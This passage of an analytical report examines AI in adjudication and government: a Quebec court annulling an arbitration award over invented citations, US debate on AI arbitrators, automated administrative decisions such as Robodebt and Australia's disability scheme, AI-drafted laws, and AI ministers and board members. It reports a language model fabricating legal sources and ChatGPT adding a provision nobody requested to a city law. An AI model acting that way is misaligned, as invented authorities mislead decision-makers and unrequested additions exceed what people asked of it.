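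No one had direct evidence that the arbitrator had used AI. The health authority argued that the court should not assume AI use without an expert. Sheehan replied that a civil court needs proof only on the balance of probabilities, and that the invented sources could only mean that the arbitrator had delegated the decision and given up the job of checking it. The authority also cited cases in which the Federal Court had accepted immigration decisions made with a government program called Chinook. In those cases, the evidence showed that an officer had made the decision, and the government described Chinook as a spreadsheet tool that contained no AI.

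The court's inference goes slightly beyond the evidence. The five fictitious sources show that the arbitrator did not check the citations, and they make it very likely that a language model wrote that part of the award. They leave open whether the arbitrator or the model decided that the claim was too late, because the arbitrator could have reached that view at the hearing and then asked a model to find support for it. Failing to check the sources would still be serious, but in that case the arbitrator would not have delegated the decision.

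This breach of procedure was serious enough to annul the award because the invented decisions were central to the reasoning and a party could reasonably believe that checking them would have made the arbitrator reconsider. The court ordered the parties to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days. Osman can therefore argue its case again, though it may lose for the same reason as before.

Under Sheehan, an award might still survive if the arbitrator made little use of AI or used it on a minor issue. The same breach might matter less in an appeal or a judicial review, where a court can examine the decision itself and uphold it if it is correct or reasonable. The Sheehan court did not need to consider parties who had agreed to AI drafting. Because much of its reasoning starts from the parties' choice, an agreement like the AAA's would probably answer the complaint about delegation, as long as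 the arbitrator carried out the promised review.

The decision may influence courts outside Canada. According to Kluwer Arbitration Blog, the ground in Quebec's code closely matches one in the New York Convention, the main treaty on enforcing foreign awards, and one in a model law that many countries have copied. Most courts applying those texts also ask whether the breach was serious or affected the result.

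Invented citations will be a less useful clue to AI use as models make fewer of them. An arbitrator who handed an entire case to a more reliable model, and signed an award that cited real precedents, would have delegated more than the arbitrator in Quebec but left less evidence. Losing parties would then have to rely on arbitrators to disclose their use of AI. Law360's *2026 Int'l Arbitration Trends* reports that the Silicon Valley Arbitration and Mediation Center's 2024 guidelines include a duty to disclose AI output from outside the record that influenced the arbitrator's understanding of the case.

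LaPaglia v Valve shows how hard it can be to get a US court to rule on an arbitrator's use of AI. LaPaglia, who had lost an arbitration, accused the arbitrator of secretly using AI to draft the award. He argued that the arbitrator had exceeded the powers granted by the parties, because they expected a human to decide. In December 2025 a federal court dismissed the case without considering the accusation. LexisNexis' *US District Court dismisses petition to vacate AAA award* (2026) explains that the Federal Arbitration Act does not by itself let a federal court hear such a challenge, and that LaPaglia had no other basis for bringing it there.

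### Would the Federal Arbitration Act cover an award made by AI alone?

American lawyers disagree about whether a court could confirm an award that no human arbitrator had considered. The Federal Arbitration Act requires courts to confirm awards "made pursuant to the arbitration", but it does not define arbitration or arbitrator. If a purely AI award falls outside the Act, the parties can still obey it voluntarily, but the winner could not use the Act's quick route to a court judgment.

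*Stranger Disputes* (Szalai, 2024) concludes from the Act's history, values, policy and text that the Act would support an AI arbitrator and make its awards binding. The merchants who campaigned for the Act wanted fast, practical ways to settle disputes, and Szalai reads it as an open framework that lets parties design their own methods.

Broyde and Mei (2024), in *Don't Kill the Baby!*, rely more on the parties' contract. Section 2 of the Act makes agreements to arbitrate "valid, irrevocable, and enforceable", and the Supreme Court has repeatedly told judges to enforce them according to their terms. Courts have accepted unusual procedures, including arbitration without a live hearing. Broyde and Mei quote a 1994 opinion in which Judge Richard Posner wrote that "parties can stipulate whatever procedures they want", short of trial by battle or ordeal or, "more doubtfully, by a panel of three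 monkeys". The quotation supports them less than they suggest, because one of Posner's possible exceptions is a non-human decision-maker.

On the other side, Evans begins with what the words meant when Congress passed the Act. The Supreme Court now holds that a statute's meaning is fixed at its enactment, and legal and general dictionaries from 1910 and 1913 define an arbitrator as a "person". Section 7 lets arbitrators summon witnesses to "attend before them", which does not naturally describe uploading a statement to a program. Another US statute extends "person" to companies, but Evans replies that a company can act only through human beings.

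In Letters Blogatory's *The Robot Arbitrator Can't Issue Confirmable Awards*, the lawyer Folkman tries to make the narrowest possible case that courts cannot confirm an AI's award under the Federal Arbitration Act. The Act's sentence on confirming awards does not mention an arbitrator, so Folkman first shows that the Act requires one. The heading of that section refers to the "award of arbitrators", and section 5 provides for a single arbitrator unless the parties agree otherwise. Folkman then argues that an arbitrator must be human.

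The dictionaries are weaker evidence than they look, because their editors wrote "person" when nothing else could decide a dispute in 1910, not because they had considered machines and excluded them. Section 10 of the Act, which lists the grounds for cancelling an award, is better evidence, because the failings it describes, such as corruption and partiality, seem particular to people. Broyde and Mei draw the opposite conclusion from the same text, arguing that an AI cannot commit misconduct, so using one keeps the process sound. Evans answers that an AI can still be biased or invent facts, and that the parties would then have no remedy.

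Evans overstates the gap, however, because some of the grounds do not depend on what was in the arbitrator's mind:

| Ground for cancelling an award | Evans's objection | Could a court apply it to an AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption, fraud or undue means produced the award | An algorithm cannot intend to deceive | Yes, if a party cheated, for example by forging a document |
| The arbitrator was evidently partial or corrupt | An algorithm has no interests or loyalties | Doubtful, even if the model regularly favoured one type of party |
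| The arbitrator was guilty of misconduct, such as refusing to hear relevant evidence | An algorithm cannot be guilty | Perhaps, because a court could see that the system had ignored the evidence |
| The arbitrator exceeded their powers | An algorithm does not understand its limits | Yes, by comparing the award with what the parties had asked it to decide |

The serious gap is in how courts test for partiality. They usually look for a financial interest or a relationship, and a model trained on past construction awards might have neither but still favour contractors over their customers. Human arbitrators can also have a general leaning that is hard to prove, but a party can reject one arbitrator and choose another, while every user of the same model gets the same leaning.

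The supporters' best reply is that the parties accepted this risk when they chose the AI. Evans and Folkman both answer with Hall Street v Mattel, in which the Supreme Court held that parties cannot add to the Act's grounds for cancelling an award. Evans argues that if parties cannot change the grounds, they cannot change the meaning of "arbitrator" either. The inference is reasonable but does not necessarily follow, because the Act fixes the grounds and leaves the choice of arbitrator almost entirely to the parties.

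Evans also argues that current AI only imitates judgement by finding statistical patterns. This part of the case is the most likely to weaken over time, given how well recent models apply clear legal rules in experiments, and Folkman deliberately avoids it. The argument from the text has the advantage of not depending on the AI's ability. If "arbitrator" meant a human being in 1925, even a perfect AI would not be an arbitrator.

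Evans and Folkman have the better argument under the Supreme Court's current approach to reading statutes, but courts might still reject it. Folkman admits that courts have sometimes stretched the law to respect what the parties agreed, and is "not too comfortable" predicting that they would refuse to do so here.

A purely AI award might still have legal force outside the FAA. Evans accepts that a promise to obey a computer's decision can be a valid contract, so the winner could presumably sue the loser for breach. That would be slower than confirming an award, and the loser could raise the usual contract defences. Horton, a law professor whose work Evans discusses, agrees that the FAA covers only human arbitrators but thinks state law applies to AI awards, so each state could decide whether to enforce them.

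### Consent in standard contracts

All these arguments assume that both parties really agreed to an AI arbitrator. Two construction firms that choose an AI after a dispute has started probably did agree. A customer who ticked a box to open an account may not know that the contract requires arbitration, let alone that the arbitrator is an AI. Szalai warns that companies could easily rewrite their arbitration clauses to require an AI. He considers AI arbitration unsuitable for consumer and workplace disputes, even though the Act would allow it.

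The AAA largely avoids the problem because each side has to opt in once there is a case, so someone who first learns about the AI then can still insist on the ordinary process. Fortuna Arbitration instead offers a clause that companies can put in their contracts before any dispute arises. The clause names Arbitrus, waives the right to a trial and allows notice of a claim by email. The company evidently expects consumer disputes, since it has a price list for them, starting at $225 to file and $225 to close a case.

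In its rules, Fortuna also asks the parties to waive any claim that using AI is unconscionable, meaning so unfair that a court should not enforce it. This waiver looks weak, because a customer who had no real choice about the arbitration clause had no real choice about the waiver either, and a court that found the contract unfair would have little reason to enforce the waiver.

The dispute over the FAA also affects whether states can ban AI arbitrators from consumer contracts. The Act overrides state laws that single out arbitration for worse treatment than other contracts. In 2011 the Supreme Court used it to strike down a California rule that had treated many bans on group claims in consumer contracts as unconscionable. If Szalai is right that the Act covers AI arbitrators, it might also override a state ban on them, whereas states are free to ban them if Evans and Horton are right. Szalai's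 reading makes AI awards easier to enforce between businesses, but it may also make it harder to protect consumers from them.

### What would settle the question?

In the United States, Congress could give the clearest answer by defining an arbitrator as a human being or by allowing AI arbitrators on certain conditions. Evans suggests requiring specific consent that a standard contract could not supply, reasons that the parties can follow, tests for bias, a named party responsible for the system, and new grounds of review for malfunctions and bias. Congress might also reserve some cases, such as workplace discrimination claims, for human arbitrators. The new grounds of review would do the most to fix the Act's present weakness, because they would let a court examine how the system works as well as its award.

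Without legislation, someone would have to win a case before an AI, fail to get paid and ask a court to confirm the award. That court would also need the power to hear the case, which was the obstacle in LaPaglia. An appeal court's ruling would carry more weight than a trial court's, and only the Supreme Court could settle the meaning of the Act for the whole country. An Arbitrus award might not be a good test, because a court could decide the case on the basis of the human signature without ruling on AI arbitrators.

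Portugal and the Netherlands already require arbitrators to be natural persons, and France requires it for domestic cases. A survey of 11 other jurisdictions, including the United Kingdom, India, Japan and Singapore, found none whose law clearly provides for a robot arbitrator. Parties who might need to collect money abroad therefore have a further reason to keep a human in charge.

The AAA's model is a safer choice for now. Evans thinks it is acceptable, and Folkman considers it probably consistent with the Act. The arbitrator's signature proves only that they take personal responsibility for the result. Evans's test also requires that they review the draft instead of accepting it automatically, have the expertise and information to judge it, and be free to reject it.

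The AAA could provide better evidence by having arbitrators decide a sample of cases from the original documents before they saw the AI's draft, then comparing the two results. It could also put deliberate errors in some practice drafts and count how many the arbitrators caught. If the arbitrators missed most of the errors, a losing party would have a strong argument that the AI had made the award, even if an arbitrator signed it.

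## Which government decisions are already made without an official?

Governments already issue many binding decisions without an official, mostly in tax, benefits and licensing. In Germany, a computer can send a household its broadcasting-fee notice or register a car. National laws often forbid automating decisions that involve discretion. But in August 2026, Australia passed a law that lets a computer make discretionary decisions in its disability scheme, provided it follows rules the head of the agency has written in advance.

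### Fee notices, speed limits and tax bills

The easiest decisions to automate are frequent, similar and based on facts the authority already holds. Germany's broadcasting fee is a flat charge per household, so a fee notice depends on little more than who lives at an address and whether anyone there already pays. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer (2026), in *Germany*, give this notice and vehicle registration as the practical examples of full automation under the country's general administrative law. They add that German authorities have otherwise made little use of it, partly because the law is restrictive.

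Some automated decisions are so familiar that people hardly notice them. German lawyers treat a traffic light as an administrative order to everyone at the junction. Software also sets speed limits on German motorways in real time, and these limits count as orders too. If the sign changes from 120 to 80 km/h, drivers must slow down, although no official chose the new limit.

German tax offices can issue, correct or cancel a tax assessment entirely by computer unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. An official steps in if the office's risk software flags the return as unusual, if staff pick it for a random check, or if the taxpayer uses a special section of the return to ask for an official. This last safeguard adds little work because most people will never need it, and it lets someone with an unusual source of income have an official look at the return before a wrong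 bill arrives. But it only helps people who realise that their case is unusual. The risk software's criteria are secret, so outsiders cannot check what it misses.

### Different limits in different countries

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has set a stricter test for most decisions outside tax and social security. An authority may fully automate a decision only if a specific legal provision allows it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a "margin of appreciation". An official has discretion when the law lets them choose the outcome, such as whether to revoke a licence. They have a margin of appreciation when they judge whether a legal condition is met, such as whether a candidate is suitable, and the courts will not fully re-examine that judgement.

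Seven German states have copied section 35a, but Bavaria has not. Its 2022 law drops that section's restrictions and instead requires authorities to check their algorithms regularly for appropriateness, objectivity and cost-effectiveness. Authorities must also offer non-digital advice and hearings. An automated decision that would be unlawful in Hamburg might therefore be lawful in Bavaria.

Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act permits automated decisions in general, so an agency doesn't need separate authority for each type. Finland's 2023 law is also general, but it limits automation to matters that need no individual consideration. Estonia and Norway authorise automation field by field. Nyman-Metcalf writes in *The Legal Systems Selected for Comparison* that Estonia chose this approach deliberately. Since the late 1990s or early 2000s, Estonia has treated technology as a tool and written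 it into ordinary laws, and a study the government commissioned in 2019 advised against a single AI law.

| Place | What permits automation | Which decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, general law | A specific provision for each type of decision | Those with no discretion and no margin of appreciation |
| Germany, tax | The Tax Code | Tax assessments, unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case |
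| Bavaria | A state law on digital administration | No exclusion of discretion, but regular checks on the algorithm |
| Sweden | A general permission | No exclusion of discretion in the permission itself |
| Finland | A general law | Matters that need no individual consideration |
| Estonia, Norway | The law on each field | Depends on the field |

The German and Finnish tests can give different answers. Suppose a law says that an authority "may" renew a permit. On a plain reading, Germany's section 35a rules out automation because the word "may" grants discretion, even if every fact favours the applicant. In Finland, the authority could argue that a routine renewal needs no individual consideration.

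The source of the permission also affects what the public knows. If a legislature has to approve each type of decision, anyone can read in the statutes what computers may decide, and legislators can object before a system starts. A general permission is quicker and doesn't require a vote on every new program, but people need another way to find out which decisions an agency has automated.

### Why laws stop at discretion

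Discretion became the usual limit on automation partly because German authorities still use mainly rules-based systems, which handle discretion poorly. Section 35a is also meant to confine automation to decisions that courts can fully review, and courts usually leave officials some freedom over discretionary ones. Fairness is another reason. Legislators grant discretion because they cannot foresee every case, and a program that applies fixed categories would treat the unforeseen cases like all the others.

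*Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026) uses an imaginary benefit to show which decisions need human judgement. If the law gives the benefit to everyone listed as a citizen in a certain database, a computer can check the list at least as accurately as a clerk. But if the law limits it to citizens who would otherwise be at risk of poverty, somebody has to judge how likely each person is to become poor.

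An agency could avoid that judgement by deciding that people are at risk only if they have no job and less than A$10,000 in savings. A computer could then settle every claim, but it would be applying a different test from the one in the law. It would refuse an unemployed person who has A$12,000 in savings and urgently needs a A$15,000 roof repair. The official who chose the threshold would have made the judgement once for everybody, without seeing any of the cases.

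German lawyers have found several borderline cases under Section 35a. A phrase such as "prevailing public interest" may leave the authority no discretion and no margin of appreciation, because the courts can fully review how it applies the phrase. Section 35a therefore seems to permit automation, although an ordinary program could not apply the phrase sensibly. In other cases an official formally has discretion, but the facts leave only one lawful outcome, and some scholars think a computer may then decide. If an authority's internal guidelines already tell staff how to use their discretion, a computer could follow the same guidelines, but it is debatable whether either would still be exercising discretion.

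The classification has legal consequences. In Germany, a decision that a computer issues without legal authorization is normally unlawful but still takes effect unless someone gets it overturned. If the decision also required discretion, it may be void, as though the agency had never made it. An agency that misclassified one common type of decision could therefore put thousands of decisions in doubt.

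### Robodebt

Automated decisions can be unsafe even when they involve no discretion, because the rule itself can be wrong. Robodebt, which Australia used to recover welfare debts between 2015 and 2019, relied on simple arithmetic. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed only a total for a longer period, often a whole year. The software spread that total evenly across the fortnights. If the averaged earnings implied a lower benefit than the person had received, the agency treated the difference as a debt unless the person could show otherwise.

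Suppose someone earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the next 13 on benefits with no earnings. The year's total is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Imagine a simplified benefit of A$600 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$200:

| Fortnights | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings | Benefit paid | Benefit due on averaged earnings |
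|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–13, working | A$2,000 | A$1,000 | None | Not claimed |
| 14–26, on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 | A$600 | A$200 |

On the averaged figures, the person received A$400 too much in each of 13 fortnights and owes A$5,200. They actually owe nothing, because they earned the money before they claimed.

Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. But people who claim benefits often move in and out of work, so the method was least reliable for the people the scheme pursued. In this example, an official who looked at the dates of the job could have seen the mistake.

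Robodebt affected half a million people and cost taxpayers about A$2 billion to put right, according to Santow and Sacher's article for the University of Technology Sydney (2026). They say it also caused great anxiety and in some cases contributed to self-harm.

In July 2023 a Royal Commission found the scheme unlawful. One of its 57 recommendations was that the government consider changing the law to create a consistent framework for automation in public services. The commission also called for explanations, publication and independent audits, which the Ombudsman later raised when criticising the aged-care tool.

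Brennan and colleagues point out that other Australian systems that apply fixed rules have also gone wrong. In 2025 the Commonwealth Ombudsman found that the employment department had unlawfully cancelled jobseekers' income support under an automated compliance scheme that had not been updated when the law changed. Auditors who examined the system that calculates age pensions estimated that pensioners received A$1.33 billion too little and A$3.67 billion too much between July 2021 and June 2024. These totals do not separate software errors from errors caused by out-of-date information about pensioners.

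### Automated discretion in the disability scheme

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) pays for support for Australians with permanent and significant disabilities. It had 774,456 participants in March 2026, according to the Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026). The government introduced that bill in May 2026, mainly to slow growth in the scheme's cost. One part lets the chief executive of the agency that runs the scheme arrange for computers to make "evaluative determinations". The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) defines these as exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement or forming a state of mind.

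Parliament passed the bill on 19 August 2026, and the Governor-General signed it into law the next day (NDIS, 2026). The law keeps the power to automate evaluative determinations. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) records that in July the House of Representatives added a duty to publish certain automation arrangements at least seven days before they start. The House also added an independent review of the whole law in 2029. The review must examine people's rights to appeal, but the department's list of review topics does not mention automation separately.

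The government's main reason is volume. The agency processes more than 660,000 payment claims a day, many with the help of software, and the department argues that staff could not do this by hand. That is plausible, because at five minutes a claim the work would take more than 7,000 people working 7.5 hours a day. The government also wanted clear legal authority for computers to process claims, and it wanted the agency to group types of support consistently.

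The agency may pay a claim only if the chief executive is "satisfied" that the right person made it, in the right form and on time. The law treats being satisfied as a state of mind, even when it only requires comparing two dates. Without the new power for a computer to form a state of mind, a lawyer could argue that a computer cannot be satisfied of anything and that a person has to check every date.

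Before a computer can make an evaluative determination, the chief executive must publish a "standard operating procedure" that lists circumstances in which the answer must always be yes and others in which it must always be no. The chief executive must be satisfied that the circumstances are objective enough for a computer to identify and that the answers are consistent with how the chief executive might decide. Any case outside the listed circumstances goes to a person. For example, the procedure could have the computer approve a piece of equipment that is below a set price, is on an approved list and fits the participant's plan.

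The Australian law allows a computer to apply answers that a person has settled in advance, which is close to the borderline German case of internal guidelines. It expressly allows the computer to always give the same answer, although an official who did so could be unlawfully fettering their discretion.

How far this extends depends on which circumstances count as objective. A deadline is easy to check, but the Parliamentary Library notes that the bill, which cut the time limit for claims from two years to 90 days, allows late claims in exceptional circumstances. An ordinary program could not recognise such circumstances, so these claims would presumably go to a person, although a language model might be able to recognise them. As models improve, a chief executive may become satisfied that a computer can identify more circumstances, and people could end up making fewer of the decisions without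 any change in the law.

### Santow's objections

Edward Santow, a former Australian Human Rights Commissioner, has been the bill's most prominent critic on automation. In their submission to the Senate, Santow, Brennan and Sacher said they knew of no earlier Australian law that expressly allowed computers to make discretionary decisions. By 2024, 46 provisions in Australian Acts already let a computer make decisions, but parliament had added them one at a time, often without safeguards.

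They are concerned that parliament cannot veto the operating procedure. It must appear on a public register, but the chief executive writes it and decides whether its circumstances are objective enough. The House added seven days' notice, which gives disability groups a chance to spot a bad rule but not much time to get it changed.

A bigger concern is the minister's power to add new types of decision. The law lists only provisions on grouping supports and paying claims, but the minister can extend automation to anything else in the scheme through an instrument that parliament can strike down. If the decision involves discretion, the minister need only be satisfied that automation is "appropriate". The department says it left other provisions off the list because it had not yet worked out how to automate them. It is considering automating the tests of age and residence, which a computer could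 handle fairly well. But the power covers much more than these tests, and Brennan and colleagues are right that parliament has allowed for automating decisions for which no system yet exists.

Their argument that the law limits internal review is weaker. They reasoned that a computer's decision counts as the chief executive's own, and that the chief executive cannot review their own decisions. The department replies that one subsection specifically allows the chief executive to review these decisions, and that people keep every right to review they would have had if a person had decided. Santow and Sacher's article goes further and says that the bill removes regular internal review, but the bill's text doesn't seem to support this.

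The chief executive can also replace a computer's decision that is not "correct or preferable", and can backdate the replacement. The law forbids delegating this or any other automation power, because the government wanted responsibility to rest with the chief executive. But if one claim in a thousand went wrong, there would be about 660 mistakes a day, far more than one person could consider. Brennan and colleagues wanted ordinary officers to have the power so that they could correct small errors early. They also note that nobody can force the chief executive to consider a request. The power may help correct a batch of similar errors, but most individuals will have to rely on the usual reviews and complaints.

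By law, the agency's chief executive must take all reasonable steps to ensure that a computer makes only decisions a person could lawfully make, but failing to do so does not by itself make a decision invalid. Nor does failing to tell someone that a computer decided their case. The department argues that thousands of payments a day would otherwise be uncertain. That is a good reason to protect payments to participants, but a weaker one to protect refusals.

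Brennan and colleagues would allow automated discretion where it clearly benefits the person, and they complained that the government's examples all involved rejecting claims. The revised memorandum adds an example of approving cheap equipment. Distinguishing approvals from refusals is useful because a wrong refusal usually does more harm than a wrong approval of a cheap item.

These safeguards may not cover the largest decisions. From April 2027, the agency plans to set participants' budgets using an assessment tool called I-CAN. Brennan and colleagues report plans under which staff could not change the budget the tool produces and could only request a new assessment with different answers. This would resemble the binding aged-care tool. If an official still formally approved the plan, the agency might describe the tool as only assisting, and software that assists a decision-maker does not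 need authority under the new law. A participant might then have a budget that no official could change, without the published procedure or notice that would apply to an automated claim.

Parliament added stronger protection against false debts. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) lists the Senate's amendments of 18 August, none of which concerned the automation rules. One requires the agency to tell a participant that a debt exists and why, and to allow 28 days for a reply. The agency must then say whether it will recover the money and explain how it decided. People who have not kept a record in the required format may offer other evidence that they received the service. In a scheme like Robodebt, the explanation would at least have given people a chance to see that the agency had averaged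 their income, which they needed to know to challenge the debt.

### Proposed rules for the whole government

Australia still has no general law on automated decisions like those of Germany, Sweden or Finland. The Attorney-General's Department consulted on a framework in late 2024 but had published no results by May 2026. In July the government gave the Attorney-General the job of developing the framework, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. The framework would cover federal agencies and aim for "fair, accurate and transparent government decision-making".

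Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced an alternative, the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*, on 7 September 2026, about three weeks after the disability law passed. It would require agencies to disclose where they use automated decisions, let people override high-risk ones, and provide a fast and genuine review. Chaney argues that a single standard would keep agencies from repeating one another's mistakes.

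More than 80% of the people Chaney surveyed were uncomfortable with automated government decisions about them, and nearly 80% wanted mandatory rules. The more than 760 respondents came from one electorate, and people who answer a politician's survey on this subject may be more worried about it than most. The results therefore show some demand for rules but are a poor guide to national opinion.

Parliament had not passed the bill by late November, and a private member's bill has little chance without government support. An override rule that covered every disability claim would also restore the manual work that the government says is impossible, so whether the rule was practical would depend largely on which decisions counted as high-risk. Refusals of essential care would be an obvious first category.

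### What agencies disclose

People can challenge an automated decision more easily if they know a computer made it. In January 2026 the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner published an examination of the websites of 23 agencies with authority to use automated decisions, reportedly including the tax office and Services Australia, which pays welfare benefits. Only four disclosed that they used automation, iTnews reports. Nine mentioned it without confirming whether they used it, and the other ten apparently did not mention it.

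Four of the 23 agencies disclosed that they used automation, but they did not explain clearly how, and none of the 23 published a policy or guidelines on its use. The Information Commissioner's office recommended that agencies state whether they have authority to automate, which types of automation they use and for which decisions, with examples.

An agency may have legal authority to automate decisions without using it, so these figures do not show that 19 agencies were hiding automated decisions. But someone who receives a refusal from one of them cannot tell whether a person considered the case. The disability agency must now list on its website the provisions it has automated, and in any notice that the law already requires, it must state if a computer made the decision. It must also describe in its annual report the kinds of automated decision that turned out to be wrong, though it need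 not report how many there were. Without that number and the total number of automated decisions, readers cannot calculate an error rate.

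## Can an AI make policy for a government or a company?

Governments have begun to draft laws and rules with AI, but people still decide whether to adopt them. Some companies have gone slightly further. Since September 2025, an AI system has had a vote on the board of Kazakhstan's state holding company, but its vote can change a result only when the human directors are almost evenly split. No government or company appears to have let an AI choose the aims of a policy and put it into force without human approval.

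### How policy differs from a single case

A policy applies to everyone in a certain position, including people the policymakers never considered. A parking penalty affects one driver, but a ban on parking in a street applies to every driver who uses the street, so a mistake in the ban keeps affecting drivers until somebody changes the rule. Drivers who appeal can usually argue that the council applied the rule wrongly, but rarely that the rule is unwise.

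Policy also involves choosing what to aim for. An official deciding a single case mostly checks whether the facts meet conditions that someone else wrote. The people who write the conditions have to decide, for example, how much trade shopkeepers should lose to make a crossing safer for schoolchildren, and no later event can show that they weighed trade against safety correctly.

The line between making policy and carrying it out is not always sharp. The software that changes speed limits on German motorways sets binding rules for every driver there, but people chose its aims beforehand. Letting the software decide how many minutes of travel time a prevented injury is worth would be a much bigger step.

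### Laws and rules that AI drafts

A draft law is only a recommendation, but whoever writes it has some power over the policy, because busy legislators may accept details they would not have proposed themselves.

In 2023, the Brazilian city of Porto Alegre enacted a law written by ChatGPT. Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor, had asked it for a law to stop the city from charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. The council passed it unanimously and the mayor signed it. Rosário revealed ChatGPT's role only afterwards, the Associated Press reported. According to press accounts, ChatGPT also added a provision he had not requested, which gave the city 30 days to replace a meter and exempted the resident from paying for water if the city missed the deadline.

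The councillors could have removed the deadline, and they might also have accepted it from a human assistant without asking who wrote it. But the deadline determines who bears a loss, and a councillor who knew where it came from would have had a reason to ask whether anyone had calculated the cost.

In January 2026, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. A presenter told staff that Gemini could do 80–90% of the writing, and the department hoped to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days. Its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said rules only had to be "good enough", not perfect. An official still signs each rule. For most rules, the department must also publish a proposal, invite comments and answer the important ones.

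The comments are probably a better safeguard than the signature, because commenters have a reason to look for mistakes, but they take a long time to process. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) describes how the Environmental Protection Agency took three years and handled 700,000 comments to change one number in its air-quality standard for fine particles. Writing the first draft faster would save little of that time, so Caputo would also use AI to group similar comments, and the agency could then answer each objection once. This would help, but if the same software drafts the rule, sorts the objections and writes the replies, the official who signs may never read an objection in the objector's own words.

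The United Arab Emirates has the most ambitious plan. In April 2025, its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office that would use AI to write new laws and propose changes to old ones. The government expected this to make lawmaking up to 70% faster. It later announced that a "National AI System" would join the cabinet as an advisory member in January 2026. Rulers and ministers still enact the laws, but the elected members of the federal assembly have little power to block a law, so fewer outsiders can question a poor draft than in Porto Alegre or Washington.

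AI agents can already generate legislation and even constitutions, as Kolt (2026) notes in *Superintelligence and Law*, so ability is no longer the main obstacle. Kolt also warns that the content of the law could become more centralised and brittle. If hundreds of councils asked the same model for a law on stolen meters, the 30-day deadline might appear in every council's law, along with any mistake in it.

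### Albania's AI minister

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella minister for public procurement, the state's buying of goods and services. Rama promised that Diella would gradually take over decisions on tenders and make them free of corruption. Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* that the state's information technology agency built Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI before Rama named it minister. The presidential decree on the new government made Rama responsible for the system.

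A year later, Diella had much less power than its title suggests. In the planned procurement system, technology would support every step but people would still make the decisions, according to a government account, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Diella is to collect a company's details from more than 40 public registers, which would spare bidders much paperwork. Rama also wants it to oversee technical specifications, budget ceilings and the evaluation of bids, but said it was still being prepared for this work. The government was only about to start building the system. Its economy minister hopes to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year, apparently 2027, according to the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*.

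Even a Diella that chose every winner would leave an important policy decision to someone else. Awarding a contract is a single decision, but the scoring formula is a policy that applies to every bidder. Suppose company A scores 100 for price and 60 for quality, while company B scores 80 and 90:

| Weight on price and quality | Company A | Company B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 30% | 88 | 83 | A |
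| 40% and 60% | 76 | 86 | B |

A system could add up these scores perfectly and still produce a corrupt result, because an official who wanted A to win would only have to choose the first set of weights. The honesty of the people around the system therefore matters as much as its accuracy. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that by September 2026 investigators were looking into alleged bid-rigging at the agency that built Diella.

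### An AI with a vote on a company board

Samruk-Kazyna is a holding company for many of Kazakhstan's largest state businesses, including its oil and gas, uranium, railway and electricity grid companies. The government is its only shareholder and elects its board. On 26 September 2025, the government elected SKAI (Samruk-Kazyna Artificial Intelligence), which runs on a Kazakh language model called Alem LLM, to the board. Samruk-Kazyna's *First in the Region* (2025) introduced SKAI as an independent director "with voting rights" that analyses regulations and board decisions dating back to 2008.

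The board makes policy for the whole group. In 2025 it approved a five-year action plan, changes to investment policy and rules on housing support for employees. It decides by simple majority, according to Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors and its Committees*, so SKAI's vote matters only in the rare cases when the human directors are split evenly or by one vote. If six split three to three, SKAI can carry a proposal. If seven split four to three in favour, SKAI can block it by making the vote four to four, unless the chair has a casting vote.

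SKAI took part in six of the seven meetings held after its election. One seat was empty for most of that time and its new holder missed three meetings, so at most six human directors took part in any meeting. SKAI could have broken a tie, but the attendance records do not show how anyone voted. The company says only that it uses AI to process information, analyse data and prepare recommendations for the board.

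Samruk-Kazyna no longer seems to treat SKAI as independent. The *Board of Directors* section of its 2025 sustainability report lists eight directors, four of them independent, and all four independent directors are human. SKAI should not count as independent, because it runs on the company's own infrastructure and could therefore be influenced by the managers the board supervises.

This weakness became a practical concern in November 2026, when Kazakhstan's security service detained the company's chief executive, who also sat on the board, on suspicion of a corruption-related offence. *Kazakhstan Rethinks the Future of Its $96 Billion State Fund* (Smolina, 2026) reports that President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev then ordered a reform of the company and alleged widespread corruption going back to earlier managements. The article does not connect SKAI with the allegations. But a system that relies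 on board papers cannot detect what people have kept out of them, and if the president is right, some of the past decisions SKAI analyses are poor examples to follow.

In February 2024, the Abu Dhabi investment group International Holding Company took a more cautious approach, giving an AI system called Aiden Insight a place at its board meetings as an observer. It analyses data and advises the directors but has no vote.

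### How a board could bind itself

Company law commonly prevents an AI from becoming a director. Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, requires every director to be a natural person, and Germany requires the same for its public companies. The United Kingdom requires at least one human director. The main reason is accountability. Directors owe the company care and loyalty, and a court can order them to pay compensation or ban them from running companies. These penalties would have no effect on software, because it has no money or career.

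A board can give a system similar power without appointing it as a director. In 2014, a Hong Kong investment firm called Deep Knowledge Ventures announced that an algorithm named VITAL had joined its board. VITAL was not legally a director, but the human directors agreed not to make any investment it did not support, which gave it a veto for as long as they kept to the agreement.

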